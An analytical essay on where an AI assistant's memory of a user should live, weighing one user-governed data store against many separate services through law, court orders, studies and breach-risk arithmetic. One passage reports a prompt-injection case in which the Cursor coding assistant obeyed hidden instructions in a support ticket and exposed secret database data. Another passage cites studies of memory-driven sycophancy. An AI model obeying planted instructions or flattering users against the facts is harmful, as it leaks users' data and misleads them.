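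The Commission proposal that matters most for encrypted storage would have stopped some data from counting as personal even if it could be used to identify someone. A host without keys might then have argued that the records on its disks were not personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this change and kept the existing definition of personal data. They supported rules to make it simpler for organisations to handle "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Depending on what counts as excessive, these rules could affect users who repeatedly ask an assistant's provider to erase a fact that keeps coming back.

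The Commission proposed replacing mandatory notification for intermediaries with voluntary registration. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that only registered companies could use an official EU label. The European Commission's *Digital package* presents this as a way to make market entry easier. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* objects that the existing label was meant to be backed by enforceable obligations. A small pod host would have less paperwork, but its customers would have to check whether it had registered.

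Later drafts restored some obligations. A Council text from spring 2026 required intermediaries to offer fair and non-discriminatory access, including on price, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The Parliament's draft report in June also contained new rules on intermediaries (MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026)).

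### State law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law for consumers, so most of these rights come from the states. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, and to stop companies from selling it. Loomba and Leong point out that the Act expressly treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. But the right to deletion applies to information a business collected "from the consumer", so it is less clear that a company must delete its own inferences.

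Virginia's privacy law, which resembles those of many other states, lets people have a company delete data it obtained about them from any source, but lets them get a portable copy only of data they provided. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects health information that a company infers from other data. It also requires companies to delete data from backups, though this can be delayed by up to six months. An AI assistant's memory of a user's cough could therefore have stronger protection in Washington than its memory of the user's taste in music.

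These laws regulate businesses, so a private person who runs a data store does not take on a controller's duties. Other laws may still apply. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so the user could be liable for recording the friend without consent, wherever the audio is stored.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can override both a user's choice and a provider's deletion policy, as shown by the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang denied the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve all its chat logs. She asked whether the company could instead separate the chats that users wanted to delete, or anonymise them. OpenAI replied that it needed to delete chats to respect users' wishes and comply with privacy laws around the world.

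By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve these chats without a court order. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that Wang wanted to learn whether deleted chats contained more evidence of copyright infringement than others.

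District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That concern is plausible, but it better supports keeping a sample than keeping everyone's deleted chats, including those about illness or divorce.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and developers who used OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Willison notes that it also covered temporary chats. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, as were API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their requests and so had nothing to preserve.

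Suppose a user deleted a chat on 20 April 2025. It disappeared from their account immediately, and OpenAI would normally have erased it from its systems by 20 May. If the chat was still on those systems on 13 May, OpenAI had to move it to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had chosen. In late October OpenAI said that it still held limited data from April to September and would not hand it over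 "at this time". Some chats that people outside Europe deleted that spring and summer may therefore still exist.

The publishers have obtained other chats. On 5 January 2026 the court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million logs without identifying details, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million in March. Even without names, a conversation that mentions a chest clinic, a small town and a friend with asthma could identify the user.

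In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. They asked the judge to penalise the company for hiding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). A provider that stores readable chats can face legal demands both to delete them and to keep them.

### What an order can obtain in each design

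Courts and authorities in many countries can order an AI company to release particular conversations for criminal investigations, lawsuits or regulatory checks, according to *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay published by the OECD. It suggests that governments consider giving these conversations some of the special legal protection given to health information and lawyers' records. Until they do, the data an order can obtain depends largely on what its recipient has stored and can read.

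| Who receives the order or seizes the data | What they can probably provide or read | What they probably cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A provider with readable memory | Chats, memories, inferences and logs | Data it has fully deleted |
| A single service, such as a mail company | Its own records | Other services' records |
| A host without keys | Encrypted files, account details, and the times and internet addresses of connections | The readable text |
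| An attested cloud that keeps nothing | Account details and perhaps the times of requests | The contents of past requests |
| Police with the user's phone | Everything on the phone, if they can unlock it | Data stored only elsewhere, unless the phone is signed in to it |

A host without keys protects the user well against a demand for past records, but a government can also demand a change to the system. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way to unlock the phone. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain, after the press reported that the government had secretly demanded access. In an attested cloud, a public software log would make such a change harder to hide, but it could not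 stop a government from ordering the service to close.

A phone is the weakest point if the police can unlock it, because it may contain the whole archive and, as ORISA showed, remnants of deleted chats. American police generally need a warrant to search a phone, but courts disagree on whether police can make its owner unlock it. In 2024 one federal appeals court upheld officers' use of a man's thumb to unlock his phone. In 2025 another ruled that forcing a suspect to unlock his phone with his thumb violated his right not to incriminate himself. In Britain, people can go to prison for refusing an order to disclose a password.

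Encryption also gives little protection in a lawsuit against the user. The court can order the user to produce the records, just as it can order a company. If the user destroys the key after a lawsuit has begun, the court may treat this as destroying evidence.

### Does holding the data give people more power?

*Personal information management systems* describes how supporters of personal data stores want to move data and computation away from organisations to give people more control. This helps users when access is compelled, because an order for readable text has to go to the person with the keys, who then knows about it and can challenge it. By contrast, the ChatGPT users whose deleted chats OpenAI had to keep were not parties to the lawsuit, and many probably never heard of the order.

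On the other hand, OpenAI's lawyers opposed the order for months and eventually had it lifted for most new chats. Someone who receives a demand for their own store has to find and pay a lawyer, or give in. They are also responsible for the store's security. If a provider leaks the referral letter, an EU user can complain to a regulator and claim compensation, but nobody owes them compensation if they exposed it themselves by misconfiguring a home server.

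Holding the data also takes work. EFF advises people with sensitive data to list all the software they use, find out which programs have added AI features, and check extensions and connected services often. With a user-governed store, the user would still have to judge each request. The OECD essay raises the problem of a user's death. Heirs may have a legal right to the archive but be unable to open it unless the user shared the password.

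How much responsibility moves to the user depends on the type of store. Someone with a server at home has to handle security, backups and legal demands alone. With a hosted store, the user can keep the keys and set the access rules, while the host remains responsible under the GDPR for securing its systems. This keeps most of the protection against compelled access and leaves the user with fewer duties, but the user can still lose the keys.

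## One store or many: the arguments tested

A hosted store whose user holds the keys divides the legal duties fairly well, but the choice between one store and many services also depends on what each one offers and exposes. The case for a single user-governed store has four premises:

- An assistant helps more when it can combine data from different parts of a person's life.
- One point that checks every request is easier to secure and inspect than many.
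- People can govern such a store.
- Services will stop keeping their own copies.

The case for leaving data with many services has three:

- Separation limits breaches and unwanted inferences.
- No company gains enough data to lock users in.
- Failures stay local.

### Does combined data improve help?

In *Economies of scope in data aggregation* (2023), Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues used Dutch health data to measure the value of combining different kinds of facts. They kept the number of people the same and gave prediction programs more facts about each person. A 1% increase in the number of facts made health predictions 0.087% to 0.132% more accurate. At that rate, doubling the facts would improve accuracy by about 6% to 10%. The returns increased until the programs had about three-quarters of the facts, then diminished.

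Those programs learned from many people's records, whereas an assistant mostly needs the right facts about one person. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryCD*, ran a closer test with real Amazon reviews. Language models predicted how many stars shoppers had given home and kitchen products, using the same shoppers' reviews of other things. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Reviews the model could use | Average error, in stars |
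|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Electronics | 0.30 |
| Books, electronics and personal care | 0.35 |
| The same three, organised by a memory program | 0.32 |

Reviews from all three categories combined were better than none, but reviews from the most closely related category alone were better still. Book reviews contained little about kitchen equipment and probably distracted the model. Combining all three did give GPT-5 its best results on another task, ranking products by likely interest. All the reviews came from one shopping site, so the test is weak evidence about combining mail with health records.

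Extra memories can also make an assistant too agreeable. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when the facts don't support them. The average failure rate was 19.3% without memory and about 37.5% to 44.9% with it, even though the memories were truthful. If a user once called their cough "just an allergy", an assistant might repeat that view instead of suggesting they see a doctor.

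*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much higher failure rates across 18 models, with medians of 97% for sycophancy and 53% for answers distorted by irrelevant memories. The researchers had used a search program to find memories and questions that made models fail, so those figures don't describe everyday use. The comparison in *Beyond Similarity* is more informative because it includes a test without memory.

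Combining data therefore helps when the assistant selects what is relevant, but none of these results depends on storing the data together. An assistant could fetch the referral letter from the mail service and a free hour from the calendar, use both for one request, and discard them. The benefit comes from combining a few records when they are needed, which either design can allow.

### Is one checkpoint safer?

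With a single store, an auditor can examine one set of rules and one log. The user also has one login to protect instead of ten. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) found that stolen login details are the most common way into organisations and played a part in 43% to 60% of incidents over the past decade.

The objection to a single store is that anyone who gets past its access controls can reach all the data. *MemTrust* warns that bringing mail, documents and messages together creates a more valuable target, since one breach could expose a comprehensive profile.

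Central AI services have already had such failures. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes a database at the AI company DeepSeek that researchers found open to the public in January 2025, which gave anyone who accessed it full control over its contents. A breach of the chatbot service OmniGPT the next month compromised more than 34 million messages and 30,000 accounts. These companies held many customers' data together, so the cases count mainly against provider-held memory. They would also count against a pod host that could read all its customers' pods, but much less against a host without the keys.

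A single checkpoint is easier to inspect, then, but it has to be considerably more secure than the services it replaces.

### The connection-count argument

*Data Portability Revisited* counts n(n − 1)/2 links among n services and argues that this is a reason to centralise, because each added service brings a rapidly growing risk of breaches. Eighty services would have 3,160 links among them, while a central store would need only 80.

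The formula counts every pair, so it gives the number of actual links only if every service exchanges data with every other, including a music app with a dentist. In the system the article criticises, two services exchange data when the user requests it, so most pairs would never be linked. If each of the eighty services exchanged data with three others, there would be 80 × 3 / 2 = 120 links. A central store would need 80 links, so it would save 40 rather than the 3,080 implied by the formula.

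The number of links is also a poor measure of risk. A link that carries a delivery address once is less dangerous than one that lets an app read a whole health history. All 80 links to a central store lead to the same collection, so an attacker who gains broad permission through any of them could read data from many services. The argument does show that building a separate connection for every pair is expensive, which is a good reason for common standards.

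Some of the authors have commercial interests in this area. Paulius Jurcys co-founded Prifina, which the article cites as an example of the "human-centric" model it prefers. The article also criticises the pods sold by Inrupt, which takes a competing approach. Michael Fertik runs the investment firm Heroic Ventures and the company Modelcode.ai, whose connection to personal data stores is less clear. The other two authors, Mark Fenwick and Timo Minssen, are law professors. The title page lists these affiliations. The commercial interests have no bearing on the faults in the counting argument, but they are a reason to be more cautious about the comparison between Prifina's model and Inrupt's.

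### Do people want central control, and can they use it?

Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, studied AI agents that would manage a person's privacy across all their accounts. They first interviewed 12 American adults who were worried about how apps handled their data. One woman had quit Uber after a driver obtained her personal information and harassed her. She did not know that Uber had since improved its protection for passengers. While preparing for the interview, she found old addresses in her accounts that she had forgotten.

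The researchers identified nine problems from the interviews and invented nine agents to address them. In a survey, 116 people each looked at three illustrated stories about the agents, rated how well each agent would solve the problem, and ranked the three. The researchers used a statistical model to combine these answers into one ranking. The table shows five of the nine.

| Rank | Agent | What it would do | Median effectiveness, out of 5 |
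|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital Identity Manager | Show what the user's public accounts reveal and suggest ways to stay anonymous | 4 |
| 2 | Dynamic Privacy Preference Agent | Learn the user's preferences and apply them to data already shared | 4 |
| 3 | History Sweeper | Delete past inputs at intervals set by the user | 4 |
| 5 | Summary Bot | Regularly summarise what the user has entered in every app | 3 |
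| 9 | Simulated Privacy Community | Model people's preferences so that users can protect one another's privacy | 4 |

Of the 37 people who ranked the Digital Identity Manager, 21 put it first. If they had chosen at random, about 12 would have done so. In the model, it had an 80% chance of beating the lowest-ranked agent.

Xu and Li emphasise that the top three agents all deal with data people have already shared and do at least part of the work themselves. The Digital Identity Manager fits this pattern only partly, because it also advises people when they register new accounts. Still, the two agents with the lowest effectiveness ratings only gave information or advice for the user to act on.

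This supports the idea that people want central control, but many would rather delegate it than exercise it themselves. Someone who wants an agent to clean up old posts may not want to decide which assistant can read which category of health data. The agents would also work on people's existing accounts. One participant wanted a single app that could update their content on several social media services. That requires one place to manage the data, which can stay stored on the separate services.

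The study can't show whether people would govern a store well, because nobody used a working agent. Each story also ended with the problem solved, which probably made the agents look more effective. The researchers acknowledge that the participants, Americans recruited online, were probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

Some participants recognised the danger of concentrating control. One wrote, "If the app gets hacked/compromised, all your important data is in one place." Xu and Li add a case in which the coding assistant Cursor had wide access to a company's database through the database service Supabase. The assistant read a support ticket containing hidden instructions, followed them, and posted secret data where the attacker could see it. An agent that manages every account would be open to the same attack, even if each account's data stayed with its own service.

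### Will services give up their copies?

A personal data store replaces services' own collections of data only if the services delete those collections. They have little reason to, because they can copy the data to the store at almost no cost and keep the original. For example, a shop can give a customer their purchase history and keep using it for recommendations.

The model that *Data Portability Revisited* favours doesn't depend on deletion either. It lets a user collect location data from Google Maps and purchase records from Amazon, but both companies could keep the originals. In one BBC trial, selected users gathered their BBC and Spotify histories in pods so that the BBC could personalise its suggestions. Such a pod is useful, but it adds another copy of the data. The article makes a similar criticism of Inrupt's approach, in which several organisations may each give the same person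 a pod.

Public services may be a better case. The article describes a project in Flanders meant to let residents enter a new address once for every government department to use. If departments read the address from the pod when they need it, they have less reason to maintain separate records. They would still keep some records, since a tax office has to know where it sent last year's bill.

Battiston proposes a compromise in which services keep only totals and averages. A running app could show how long runners take to complete a route without storing everyone's heart rate and location. Those details would stay in personal stores, and the central database would receive a figure only if it covered enough people, say at least 100. This was a research plan, not a finished system. The approach suits services that need statistics better than it suits a clinic, which needs each patient's records.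 Of the four premises for a single store, the expectation that services will delete their copies has the least support.

### A breach calculation

Suppose ten services each hold one unit of data about a person, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. The alternative is one store that holds all ten units and has the same risk. Assume for now that the services delete their copies when the store opens.

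The expected loss is the chance of each breach multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over all breaches. The two designs have the same expected loss if harm adds up across records, but a single store has a higher one if harm grows with the square of the amount stolen together.

| How harm grows | Ten services | One store | Risk at which the store breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the data | 10 × 2% × 1 = 0.2 | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | 2% |
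| With the square of the data | 10 × 2% × 1² = 0.2 | 2% × 10² = 2 | 0.2% |

In the second case, the store has to be ten times safer. Even when the expected losses match, the two designs feel different to the user. With ten independent services, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With one store it is 2%, but a breach exposes everything.

Harm might grow with the square of the amount of data because records reveal more in pairs. A home address and a calendar together show when a house is empty. Ten units of data form 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of units. But many pairs reveal nothing new, so the right figure is probably between the two rows. If harm grew with the power of 1.5, for example, the store would have to be about three times safer.

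The calculation also treats every breach separately, which favours the ten services, because a criminal can combine files stolen in different years. If one criminal obtains everything stolen over ten years, and harm grows with the square of the amount of data stolen, the store needs to be only about four times safer than each service, with a yearly risk of 0.5%.

Real risks may be higher than 2%. The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical organisation's chance of a significant security incident within a year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. That estimate is based on publicly known incidents and includes attacks that disrupt a service without exposing customers' data. Raising the risk equally for every organisation barely changes the comparison, because the break-even point depends on how much safer the store is than the services.

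A tenfold improvement would be hard to get by choosing a careful host alone. Across the eight sectors for which the study gives current figures, the yearly risk ranges from 4.1% in entertainment to 11.2% in manufacturing, less than a threefold difference. Encryption with a key that only the user holds could reduce the risk more, but the main danger would then come from the user's phone and the assistants that can read the store.

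If the services keep their copies, they still contribute an expected loss of 0.2 and the store adds its own, so no amount of security can make the total smaller than before. A person might still want the store for its convenience, but not to reduce the damage from breaches. If half the services delete their data, the store has to be twice as safe as each service when harm adds up, and twenty times as safe when harm grows with the square.

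Under the squared model, it may also be wise to leave some things out of a store. The first unit adds 1 to the potential harm, while the tenth adds 10² − 9² = 19. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues found that the benefit of extra facts eventually shrinks, so the last few sources could add the most potential harm for the least benefit. Therapy notes that the assistant almost never needs are an obvious candidate for exclusion.

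Assistants weaken the case for separate services too. Under squared harm, an assistant that can read all ten services and has a 2% risk of takeover adds an expected loss of 2, ten times the loss from the services themselves. Narrow permissions that expire quickly would reduce this loss in either design, and might matter more than where the records are stored.

### Separation and unwanted inference

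A pharmacy that knows only a person's medicines can infer less about that person than a company that also has their calendar. Separating data between AI agents reduced inappropriate sharing in the workplace tests by Gupta and colleagues, but the agents also missed many facts they needed.

Information held by separate services can still identify a person if someone links it, even when no company combines its databases. The woman who had quit Uber told Xu and Li that someone on a dating app could search for her name on Google and find her account on Strava, an exercise-tracking app. Strava showed her real name and location data, although she had not given her full name on the dating app.

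Several services may also belong to one company, so ten apps may give a user fewer than ten independent barriers. Some participants suspected that apps with the same owner shared their data, and the same woman was uneasy about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which all belong to Meta.

An assistant makes it even easier to link records. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) argues that testing each component alone is not enough, because information flows between components and over time. Storing records separately therefore limits inference only as long as nobody, including the assistant, can read several services' records together.

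### Lock-in

*MemTrust* notes that an assistant with a rich record of its user is hard to switch away from, because a new one has to start again. If the data is divided among ten services, none of them has the whole record.

However, each service can make its share of the data hard to move. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* points out that makers of health and wearable devices restrict users' access to their data, and that discontinuing a product can leave data stranded in its maker's system. Ten services might then create ten smaller forms of lock-in. An assistant that connects to them all can also build a memory that none of them has, and that memory may be the hardest part for the user to replace.

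A single store can avoid lock-in if it uses documented formats and the user can move it to another host. If it uses a private format, it could create the worst lock-in. Open formats and working exports therefore matter more to lock-in than the number of stores does.

### Do failures stay local?

If a mail service fails, the calendar and health services normally keep working, but if a single store holding all three kinds of data fails, the assistant loses access to all of them. Separation therefore helps someone who only wants to check their next appointment.

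Distributing data across services helps less with a task that needs several of them at once. The clinic visit requires the recorded conversation, the calendar, the mailbox and the health history. If each is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, all four are available together 0.99⁴ ≈ 96.1% of the time, compared with 99% for a single store with the same reliability. Services that use the same cloud company or login system may also fail together.

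Keeping the store on the user's own computer limits failures in another way, because a breach at a central company can't reach it. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent that works this way, but acknowledges that someone who breaks into the computer can read the profile stored there. Such a break-in affects only one household, though it can expose all of that household's data at once.
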